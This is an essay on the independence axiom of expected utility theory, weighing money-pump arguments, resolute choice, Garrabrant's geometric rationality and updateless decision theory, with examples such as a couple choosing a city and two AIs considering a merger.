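Someone who prefers A to B but cannot compare ApC with BpC also violates the strong version, and Gustafsson rules out this case by assuming completeness. In 2020 Gustafsson thought that money-pump arguments could probably not establish completeness, but the book offers a money pump for it.

The simplest attempt starts with a person who has no preference between A and B, or between B and A⁻, which is A with a small loss. She may exchange A for B and then B for A⁻, leaving her worse off than when she started. But she can refuse either exchange. The book's longer series does force a loss, if she must avoid any step that might leave her worse off and cannot leave her better off.

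Thornley suggests that she could instead adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In an online reply, Gustafsson objects that this gives up separability, since once she has exchanged A for B, it should not matter to her that she could have kept A. But the policy only settles choices where she has no preference between the options, so she never acts against a preference. And if she is certain that she will follow it, exchanging A for B seems to carry no risk. In the book, Gustafsson holds that she must avoid the exchange even then, which is hard to accept.

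So someone like Lederman's consumer, who has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges, can reasonably resist the argument for the strong version. The investor cannot use this defence, because her ranking is complete and transitive and respects dominance, and she violates even the weak version. If she also accepts reduction, her only promising reply is to reject separability.

### The case against keeping to a plan

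The resolute investor, whom McClennen defended, refuses both offers and keeps the gamble after tails, so she doesn't lose the £5. Gustafsson assumes separability for most of the book and defends it near the end by asking how the investor manages to keep the gamble. The book distinguishes six forms of resolute choice, one of which is the policy Thornley suggests. Under the other forms, the investor has four ways to explain why she keeps the gamble.

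She may gamble after tails because she planned to, even though she would then rather have the £30. According to Gustafsson, this is irrational because her preference already takes account of everything she cares about. The plan was a good means to her ends before the toss, but following it no longer serves them now that she prefers the £30.

This objection depends on what "preference" means. If it means how the investor would rank the £30 and the gamble had there been no coin, acting against it is irrational only if the coin no longer matters, which is the separability claim. If it means her overall judgement about what to do now, a resolute person who decides to gamble is acting on that judgement. But she still needs a reason for that judgement. *On The Independence Axiom* compares her with people who keep commitments that have become burdensome. Such people usually have someone relying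 on them or a reputation to protect, and the investor has neither.

She may instead change her preference, so that after adopting the plan she wants the gamble. Gustafsson counts this as a success for money-pump arguments, because if a person has to give up her preferences to escape exploitation, there was something wrong with them. Changing her preference is also an option that the original tree did not contain, and it may take effort. Suppose the investor would pay £6 to avoid that effort. Changing her preference is then worth £50.25 to her and paying the exploiter is worth £51.25, so she pays the exploiter.

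Both points are objections to someone who has to change her own preferences. They are weaker against Machina's investor, who never preferred the £30 in this situation. She prefers the £30 when there has been no coin toss and the gamble when heads would have paid £100. She had both preferences from the start, so she gives up nothing and spends no effort. She also keeps the preference between whole lotteries that violates independence.

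Another possibility is that adopting the plan makes her unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson's reply, which seems decisive, is that people who have made a plan can obviously still break it. A binding device, such as written instructions to a friend, would change the decision tree, and the money pump concerns people without such a device.

Finally, she may care about keeping to her plans, so that "nothing, having kept to my plan" is a different outcome from "nothing". Gustafsson argues that having made a plan does not in itself give her a reason to follow it. Her reasons for making it either still apply or have lapsed, and if they have lapsed, she would be honouring a sunk cost by insisting on the plan.

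Some people value steadfastness, and the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that honouring sunk costs is not always wrong. This does not help the investor, who cares only about money and wanted to show that it is reasonable to violate independence. If she can reasonably care about her plans, having a plan changes the outcomes she compares after tails, and her choices may satisfy the axiom after all.

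Gustafsson's case is therefore strong against anyone who treats a plan as binding in itself, but weaker against someone who says that the chance she has lost still affects what the gamble is worth. Gustafsson counts Machina among those who put facts about the past into the outcome. But the investor can hold that winning nothing is equally bad whatever the coin might have paid, and still judge the gamble as part of the lottery she started with. Gustafsson could answer that anything the investor cares about belongs in the description of an outcome. The investor would reply that how chances fit together is not a feature of any single outcome, which is why she doubted independence. One has to assume separability to reject her view.

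However, most people who would choose as Allais did would probably take the £30 after tails without considering the coin flip. The money pump is a strong argument against their preferences, because they accept separability in practice and do not want to pay for nothing.

### Can a pump support a general rule?

Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, doubts that such arguments can support expected utility as a rule for everyone, whatever they care about. A money pump requires the same outcome to occur at several points in a decision tree, which may be impossible if outcomes must include everything that matters to a person. Someone who cares about how she came by her money regards £100 from the coin and £100 from the gamble as different outcomes. She may then lack some of the preferences that the axioms require and never face a money pump that exploits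 their absence.

Schwarz suggests a repair that assumes there is one correct rule for getting from beliefs and desires to choices, whatever a person desires. We can then test a proposed rule on someone who wants only money. If the rule leads her to an avoidable loss, it is a bad rule for her, so it cannot be the correct general rule. Philosophers already reason this way about Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which the chooser cares only about getting as much money as possible. If expected utility passes this test and its rivals fail, it is plausibly the simplest general rule that passes. Schwarz presents this as a sketch with many details missing.

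The repair applies to the investor, because she wants only money and cannot appeal to richer outcomes. But it excludes only rules that lose money. Her formula loses money if she reapplies it at each choice. If she instead applies it once, at the start, and follows the resulting plan, she refuses both offers and loses nothing. To exclude that rule, a defender of expected utility would have to argue that it is less simple or that it violates separability.

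### Regret whichever way the coin lands

Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, derives the axiom from a principle about mixing. If a person prefers A to B and C⁺ to C, then she does not prefer BpC to ApC⁺, since ApC⁺ gives her something she likes better in both cases. By dominance, she prefers any improvement on C to C itself, so the principle applies however small the improvement C⁺ is. By a continuity assumption, she then does not prefer BpC to ApC either, which is the weak version of the axiom. With completeness and transitivity, the same method covers the case where she is indifferent between A and B.

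Pruss defends the mixing principle by arguing that violating it leads to regret, as it does for the investor. Let A be £30, B the gamble, C £100 and C⁺ £101. She values the even mix of B and C at £56.25 and the even mix of A and C⁺ at £47.75, so she takes the mix of B and C. If the coin lands heads, she has £100 but could have had £101. If it lands tails, she has the gamble but would rather have £30. Whichever way it lands, she will regret her choice and would pay a small fee to switch.

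She regrets the gamble after tails only if she judges it without regard to the coin. On Machina's view, the gamble is worth £41.67 to her at that point, so she is glad to have it, and on heads she has simply given up £1 for a better position on tails. The mixing principle is therefore no easier for her to accept than separability, even though this case looks worse for her than Hammond's tree, in which only tails gives her a reason to change her mind. Pruss calls the argument fairly convincing but adds, without explanation, that its conclusion is false.

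### From rationality to prediction

Thornley stresses that representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's establish which preferences a utility function can represent, and have nothing to do with exploitation. The claim that people who don't maximise expected utility can be exploited depends on money-pump arguments and all their premises. Some writers on AI safety have used this claim to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) objects that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity, and that guarding a system against offers it will never receive may not be worthwhile. Bales thinks the arguments may still show that development will push such systems closer to maximising expected utility.

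## From 2022: Garrabrant's case for dropping the axiom

Money-pump arguments assume that the rational choice at any point depends only on the outcomes that can still be reached. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, argued that this assumption is wrong and rejected the independence axiom along with it. Garrabrant's main example is a married couple who try to be fair to each other, though the argument goes back to a discussion of AI systems that began in 2008.

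### Mergers and copies

Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined two AIs. One has a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants the same for staples. They can't both succeed, but a war could leave both with nothing, so they consider merging into a single AI. If the new AI maximises the sum of their expected utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If staples had a 51 per cent chance of success and paperclips 49 per cent, it would make only staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Both might agree to an AI that chose between the goals by tossing a fair coin. But an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two options to both of those options.

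In another of Dai's examples, the AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent confident of a different combination. Trying a combination costs $1, which is worth 2 units of utility to them, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI alone would try its guess, which it values at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, value it at 1.35 and try neither, so again they would refuse to merge. This case is less relevant to independence because it depends on a disagreement about probabilities. But both examples led Dai to suggest that standard decision theory suits individuals, while an AI may have to represent a group.

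A year later Dai raised a different problem in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. The axiom seems reasonable because only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't matter. That reason doesn't apply when a person is uncertain about where in the world she is. Suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to be immune. You should prefer button C to both of the others, even though to you it is just an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B.

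This does not break the axiom for ordinary lotteries. Both people exist, so the two vaccines complement each other like Samuelson's left and right shoes, and the outcome you care about is what happens to both of you. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to Dai, extended the point to every kind of uncertainty. Nesov thought one should choose a whole strategy, with an action for each possible situation, and that a strategy can include trades between possible worlds. Suppose one agent will exist only if a coin lands heads and another only if it lands tails. Each can do a little for its own goal or a lot for the other's. Before the toss, expected progress on both goals is greater if each agent would work for the other's goal. Another reader answered that possible worlds cannot trade with each other.

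In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalled that this exchange had informed Updateless Decision Theory, which Dai wrote up two months later. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it made an observation, so it still gives weight to possibilities that the observation ruled out.

### Fallenstein's analogy with evidence

Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, defended independence to much the same readers. In Fallenstein's example, you have to bet on a coin toss. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3 per cent chance the organiser will cancel the game and send you a book instead. If you knew the game was on, you would bet on heads, and if you knew it was off, you wouldn't care how you bet, so you should bet on heads.

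Fallenstein compares this with a rule about evidence. A rational person cannot expect every possible result of an experiment to make her more confident in a hypothesis. If one result would raise her confidence and the other would leave it unchanged, she should already be more confident. Likewise, if one possible piece of news would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, she should already find the plan more attractive.

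The rule about evidence can be proved, because a person's present confidence is the average of the levels it might have after the experiment, weighted by their probabilities. The same can't be proved for attractiveness without assuming that the value of a lottery depends on its parts in a similar way. The investor who values a lottery at the average of the lower result in two independent plays rejects that assumption. She would find £30 more attractive than the gamble if she knew the coin had landed tails, and she would have no choice to make if it landed heads, but she still plans to gamble. So the analogy describes the axiom well but gives her no new reason to accept it.

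Fallenstein's ideal chooser is a perfectly rational AI that picks one lookup table, with an action for every situation it could face. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that this AI makes all its choices at once, while real people make decisions in sequence. But an updateless agent does choose a complete table before seeing anything. If the AI already knew that the game was on, it would face a different decision problem, and Fallenstein needs a reason why its preferences in the two problems should match.

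### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant's alternative, *geometric rationality*, ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of several expected utilities. Let u₁ to uₙ be utility functions whose values lie between 0 and 1, and let Eᵢ(L) be the expected value of uᵢ under lottery L. The weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to 1. The score of a lottery is then

G(L) = E₁(L)^w₁ × E₂(L)^w₂ × … × Eₙ(L)^wₙ

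A ranking is geometrically rational if some set of utility functions and weights produces it. Garrabrant treats the weights as a probability distribution over utility functions, and offers the definition only provisionally. If one function has all the weight, the score is an ordinary expected utility, so every expected utility maximiser with utilities in this range is geometrically rational. But some geometrically rational people don't maximise expected utility, such as the person choosing a holiday for two friends by multiplying their expected utilities.

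The rule solves Dai's paperclip problem. With equal weights, the merged AI does best by giving each goal a 50 per cent chance, even if staples are slightly more likely to succeed. If one AI is stronger and has a weight of 0.7, the merged AI pursues that AI's goal with 70 per cent probability.

Unlike expected utility, the score depends on where each utility function has its zero. Doubling all of one person's utilities leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. The zero therefore has to represent a meaningful outcome, such as what each person would get if they failed to agree. With that zero, the rule becomes the solution to bargaining problems that John Nash proposed in 1950. A weighted sum works with any zero points, but someone has to decide how much of one person's utility is worth a unit of another's.

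### Alice, Bob and the job in California

Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. He would like California much more than Boston, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. If he gets the offer, they will go, so they have to decide where to live if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the utilities in the table fit the story. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so the couple can rank their prospects by the product.

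| Prospect | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| California | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.213 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 29% Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.110 |

Without California, the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. With an 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer Atlanta to Boston for the remaining 20 per cent, so they violate independence. California gives Bob such good prospects that replacing Boston with Atlanta lowers his expected utility by only 9 per cent, while it raises Alice's by 30 per cent. The preference reverses once the chance of California exceeds about 19 per cent.

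The last row of the table violates the axiom in another way. If California is impossible, the couple prefer a lottery with a 29 per cent chance of Atlanta and a 71 per cent chance of Boston to either city for certain. An expected utility maximiser could at most be indifferent between the lottery and the better city.

### Why nobody can pump the couple

Suppose the couple choose the plan that ends in Atlanta, and Bob doesn't get the offer. Someone then offers to let them go to Boston instead for a penny. If they now compared the two cities as if California had never been a possibility, they would pay the penny and end up with a plan they had ranked lower.

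According to Garrabrant, Alice and Bob don't want to switch. They still count the worlds in which Bob is happy in California, so they think it's fair for Alice to get her way in this one. The other kind of money pump, in which a person pays in advance to avoid her own later choice, fails for the same reason. Alice and Bob expect to go to Atlanta as planned, so they have nothing to avoid.

The couple do not even need to have made a plan. In a variation, Bob accepts the job in California, which then loses its funding overnight. The couple compare Atlanta and Boston only after that. Garrabrant thinks they might pick Atlanta on the grounds that they would have picked it if they had considered this possibility beforehand.

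The couple's position is closer to Machina's, on which a risk that didn't come true can still matter, than to McClennen's. They don't override a preference for Boston by force of will, so the standard critique of resolute choice largely doesn't apply to them. *On The Independence Axiom* answers that critique in the same way, saying that an agent whose preference was always about the whole course of events neither acts against it nor changes it. A reader of the essay objected that anyone who lets lost possibilities count satisfies her own preferences less well than she could in her present circumstances. This objection assumes that her preferences concern only those circumstances.

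Without updatelessness, the couple's rule hardly works. Suppose California is impossible and they use a random device with a 29 per cent chance of Atlanta. Whichever city it picks, that city is worth at most 0.10 to them, while a new draw is worth 0.110 if they disregard the first. They would keep drawing and never move. They can act on a preference for a random choice only if they still count the chance of the other city after the draw.

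### How much this helps Allais and the investor

Garrabrant applies the same idea to one person, who may have several kinds of preferences that deserve fair treatment. Such a person can make Allais's choices. Suppose a bold part of her, with a weight of 0.2, assigns a utility of 0 to nothing, 0.8 to $1 million and 1 to $5 million. A cautious part, with a weight of 0.8, assigns the same outcomes 0.5, 1 and 1.

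| Option | Bold part expects | Cautious part expects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 0.8 | 1 | 0.956 |
| Three-way gamble | 0.812 | 0.995 | 0.955 |
| 11 per cent chance | 0.088 | 0.555 | 0.384 |
| 10 per cent chance | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.391 |

In both problems, the riskier option raises the bold part's expectation by 0.012 and lowers the cautious part's by 0.005. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, and in the second problem the bold part's expectation is so low that a gain of 0.012 is proportionally large. So she takes the sure million in the first problem and the 10 per cent chance in the second.

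The investor can borrow Garrabrant's reasons for letting lost possibilities count, but the rule itself excludes her preferences. She is indifferent between £25 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, but would pay to avoid a coin toss between them. A geometric mean never ranks a mixture below both of its parts, because each expected utility for the mixture lies between its values for the parts, and the geometric mean favours evenness. The rule also gives someone with a single utility function no reason to depart from expected utility.

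This affects Schwarz's proposal to test general rules of choice on a person who wants only money. If she has a single utility function for money, geometric rationality and expected utility give her the same advice, so the test cannot distinguish them. A defender of expected utility would then have to say that expected utility is the simpler rule. Schwarz allows that the argument yields a rule for ranking lotteries only for people who don't care about non-local things such as fairness. Garrabrant likewise calls the couple's preference for fairness non-local, because it concerns what happens in other possible worlds.

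Garrabrant does not have a theorem for geometric rationality like von Neumann and Morgenstern's for expected utility. In *concave utility question*, Garrabrant kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, but replaced independence with the condition that a mixture is at least as good as the worse of its two parts. A reader proved that a numerical score then represents the ranking. But Garrabrant wanted a *concave* score, which values a mixture at no less than the average value of its parts. The logarithm of the geometric mean is concave, and Garrabrant takes concavity to represent a capacity for compromise, since an agent with a half chance of what it wants has at least half of the good. Garrabrant then found a ranking of lotteries over just two outcomes that meets the condition, and even a stricter version of it, but that no concave score represents. The weaker axioms therefore allow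 rankings that no geometric mean produces, and Garrabrant doubts that simple axioms will rule them out.

### Does every argument for utility assume updating?

In a December 2022 comment, Garrabrant made the much wider claim that, as far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after an observation you stop caring about the worlds in which it went differently. Garrabrant took the example from an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which splits a choice like Allais's into stages. Once a coin has landed, Yudkowsky tells the reader that she now has a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and she is supposed to choose as if that were all that mattered.

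The claim is correct about the arguments from staged choices. Raiffa's urn, Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pumps all rely on decision-tree separability, and so, in effect, does Pruss's argument from regret. The claim also holds for Fallenstein's argument, because the couple would deny that hearing "no offer" makes Boston more attractive than Atlanta.

Other arguments don't involve observations. Samuelson's argument from mutually exclusive prizes concerns a single choice before any draw, and Savage set aside tickets 12 to 100 before anyone had drawn one. Pettigrew's argument is about how accurately a person estimates utility. None of these arguments requires an assumption about what a person should care about later.

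The arguments of Samuelson, Savage and Pettigrew may still imply that lost possibilities don't count. For anyone who accepts reduction and dynamic consistency, independence and separability are equivalent, so any successful argument for independence would have this implication. But this is an objection only if there is a separate reason to think that lost possibilities do count. Garrabrant therefore correctly identifies the premise of the staged arguments, but he needs an independent case for being updateless to answer Samuelson, Savage and Pettigrew.

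### The case for being updateless

Garrabrant argues that an agent that can examine and change itself would end up updateless. The usual illustration, which readers also discussed under Dai's 2009 post, is *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an agent that could rewrite itself then would make itself pay. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying seems to gain you nothing, and one reader's answer was to keep the $100 because the game is over.

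This is a good reason to be updateless when somebody rewards you for it, but not a reason to violate independence. The agent that pays maximises expected money over policies, and its ranking of policies satisfies the axiom. It differs from an ordinary expected utility maximiser only because the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would do after tails. In Hammond's trees, where nobody makes such predictions, an expected utility maximiser has no use for updatelessness, because after every observation it still prefers its original plan.

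So updatelessness permits violations of independence but does not require them. Dai's original version of Updateless Decision Theory maximised expected utility. In the comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai explains that this was a placeholder, at least for uncertainty about mathematical facts, and believes the problem of replacing it is still open. Garrabrant agrees that one can combine updatelessness with either kind of ranking, but sees no good argument that an updateless agent's ranking should satisfy independence. Garrabrant thinks the argument for independence depended on updating.

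An updateless couple may never be seen to violate the axiom. An expected utility maximiser who counts Alice's utility twice as heavily as Bob's gives Atlanta 1.1, Boston 0.9 and California 1.4. Like the couple, it goes to California if Bob gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, and it doesn't want to change its mind. More generally, if the couple choose one policy for their whole lives, and may randomise, then some weighted sum of their utilities also ranks that policy first, though only tied for first if the policy includes a random choice. But the sum with two-to-one weights can't reproduce the couple's preference for Boston had California never been possible. The violation lies in how their preferences differ between two decision problems, and a couple that chooses one policy for life faces only one of them.

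A defender of independence can use this to argue that the couple should fix their weights once and then maximise expected utility. Garrabrant can reply that the right weights depend on what else might happen. If Bob's prospects are very good, a small gain for Alice should count for more. This gives the couple a reason to violate the axiom, but one based on fairness rather than updatelessness.

### The job offer, compensation and an earlier toss

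One reader of Garrabrant's argument wanted to include the job offer in the outcome. The couple could then use Bob's utilities if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't, and maximise expected utility while going to Atlanta. People have defended Allais's choices with similar redescriptions, and this one fits the Atlanta decision but not the couple's other preferences. If the chance of California had been only 10 per cent, they would have planned to go to Boston, by 0.11 to 0.089, although the outcome "no offer" would have been the same. To cover both cases, the outcome would have to include how likely the offer had been. That is a fact about the lottery, and if outcomes can include such facts, any violation of the axiom can be excused.

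Another reader pointed out that Bob might have promised Alice to go to Atlanta, in which case going to Boston would upset her. Then "Boston with Alice upset" is a different outcome from "Boston", and the couple's choice can satisfy the axiom. This probably describes many real couples best. Garrabrant replied that the example concerns the couple's preferences, not Bob's, and the variation in which the money disappears overnight contains no promise.

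The same reader thought compensation would serve both of them better. If utility could pass from Bob to Alice one for one, they could move to Boston and Bob could give Alice 0.35. Alice would have 0.55 and Bob 0.15, and both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts this, and says that if such transfers are possible at a fixed rate, the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities and make the transfers afterwards. The example involves a house for life because Bob might have nothing to offer that would make up for it. So the case for violating independence is limited to conflicts in which compensation is impossible or wasteful.

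That limit matters most when the argument moves from couples to individuals. A person torn between her career and her family has one life in which to pursue both, and she can often make up for neglecting either one.

The paperclip and staple AIs could also toss a coin before they merge, and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility. No agent violates independence after the toss. Before it, the AIs are two expected utility maximisers making a deal, and whether the pair already counts as an agent that prefers a toss to either goal is largely a matter of definition. Alice and Bob lose more by this method. If Alice wins the toss, they go to Atlanta even if Bob gets the offer, and if Bob wins, they go to California or Boston. Alice's expected utility is then 0.35 and Bob's is 0.5, and the product, 0.175, is lower than for either of the plans they were considering. Because an early toss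 lets one of them decide everything, they can't agree to go to California, where Bob gains most, if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

### Whether a couple can have preferences

Harsanyi's theorem, which Diamond was answering in 1967, is the standard argument against rules like the couple's, because it shows that, under its assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof assumes that the group and each of its members satisfy the axioms, so all their expected utilities are linear in the probabilities. It also assumes that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, so the group's expected utility depends only on theirs. The only linear way to combine the members' expected utilities is a weighted sum.

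A critic of Garrabrant inferred from this that only a weighted sum should be called a group's preference. The critic wrote that groups may have good practical reasons to use other rules, but that people should describe these rules as procedures or institutions, and that calling them a kind of rationality leads others to reject the axioms by mistake.

The theorem doesn't support this conclusion by itself. Alice and Bob respect unanimous preferences, because the product is higher when both expect more. They violate the premise that the group satisfies independence, which is the point in dispute. The critic's remark about names answered a separate question, in which Garrabrant asked why Bob should be capable of having preferences if the couple is not. Diamond drew the usual line between individuals and societies. Garrabrant's question is a fair challenge to that line if people consist of parts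 with conflicting aims. But someone who finds no such parts in herself can accept the couple's concern for fairness and still obey independence in her own choices.

Fallenstein raises a different objection when discussing the parent with a car to give away. The parent may want to toss a coin, but Fallenstein asks whether she would be equally happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide which of them was better behaved, if she thought each answer equally likely. If she wouldn't, then she doesn't care about the probabilities as such. Fallenstein adds that a child's 50 per cent chance is not a property of the world, so nobody can steer the world towards it. The same objection applies to the couple, because Bob expects 0.82 but doesn't get 0.82 in any possible world. They could reply that a person who buys insurance also pays for something that depends on what might have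 happened. But someone who buys insurance and never makes a claim was still pursuing good outcomes in each world, while the couple want a balance across worlds that nobody enjoys in any of them.

### When fairness leaves everyone worse off

Gustafsson has proved a result about *ex-ante prioritarianism*, a family of moral theories that give extra weight to people with poor prospects. These theories rank options by transforming each person's expected well-being with a function that rises ever more slowly, then adding up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the ranking is the same as the couple's, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

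Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two choices. After heads, Alice and Bob can have 0.5 each, or Alice can have 0.8 and Bob 0.3. After tails, they can have 0.5 each, or Bob can have 0.8 and Alice 0.3. If they wait until they reach each choice and pick the option with the higher product, they pick the equal split, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is more than 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Before the toss, each therefore expects 0.5, but each would expect 0.55 if they picked the unequal split both times. Gustafsson shows that every version of ex-ante prioritarianism that satisfies separability has cases like this. These theories never recommend a single choice that lowers everyone's expectations, which is often why people prefer them to their rivals, but they do recommend sequences of choices that lower everyone's expectations.

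An updateless couple avoids the loss by choosing the unequal split both times. Gustafsson considers this reply too, and has two objections to it.

One is that the starting point is arbitrary. The coin toss comes first only because we drew the decision tree that way. For the original couple, the starting point can change the answer. If they judge from the week before Bob hears about the job, they give California an 80 per cent chance and plan for Atlanta. If they judge from a time when California had only a 10 per cent chance, they rank the plan that ends in Boston above the one that ends in Atlanta. Starting from each person's first choice doesn't help if Alice chooses after heads and Bob after tails, because each of them then judges from after the toss and takes the equal split. If they start from the beginning of time, people who might never have existed may have no expected well-being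 at that point. Machina's chooser already had to say how much of the past counts, and Garrabrant's examples don't answer that question.

The other objection is that the updateless couple knowingly favour the person who is better off. After heads, nobody is uncertain. Picking the unequal split takes 0.2 from Bob to give Alice 0.3 more, although they could have been equal. That is an odd result for a theory meant to give priority to the worse off. In the original example, too, if the offer never comes, Bob loses the job he wanted and has to live in the city he likes least because things would have gone well for him in a world that doesn't exist. One of Garrabrant's readers suggested giving more to whoever had the worse luck instead.

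The couple can defend the arrangement by saying that both of them would have accepted it in advance, since it raised what each could expect. This defence is strong if they did agree to it, or if they think people are bound by agreements they would have made. Someone who thinks fairness concerns what people end up with will say that Bob's lost chance of California doesn't make up for his being in Atlanta, and will let him have Boston.
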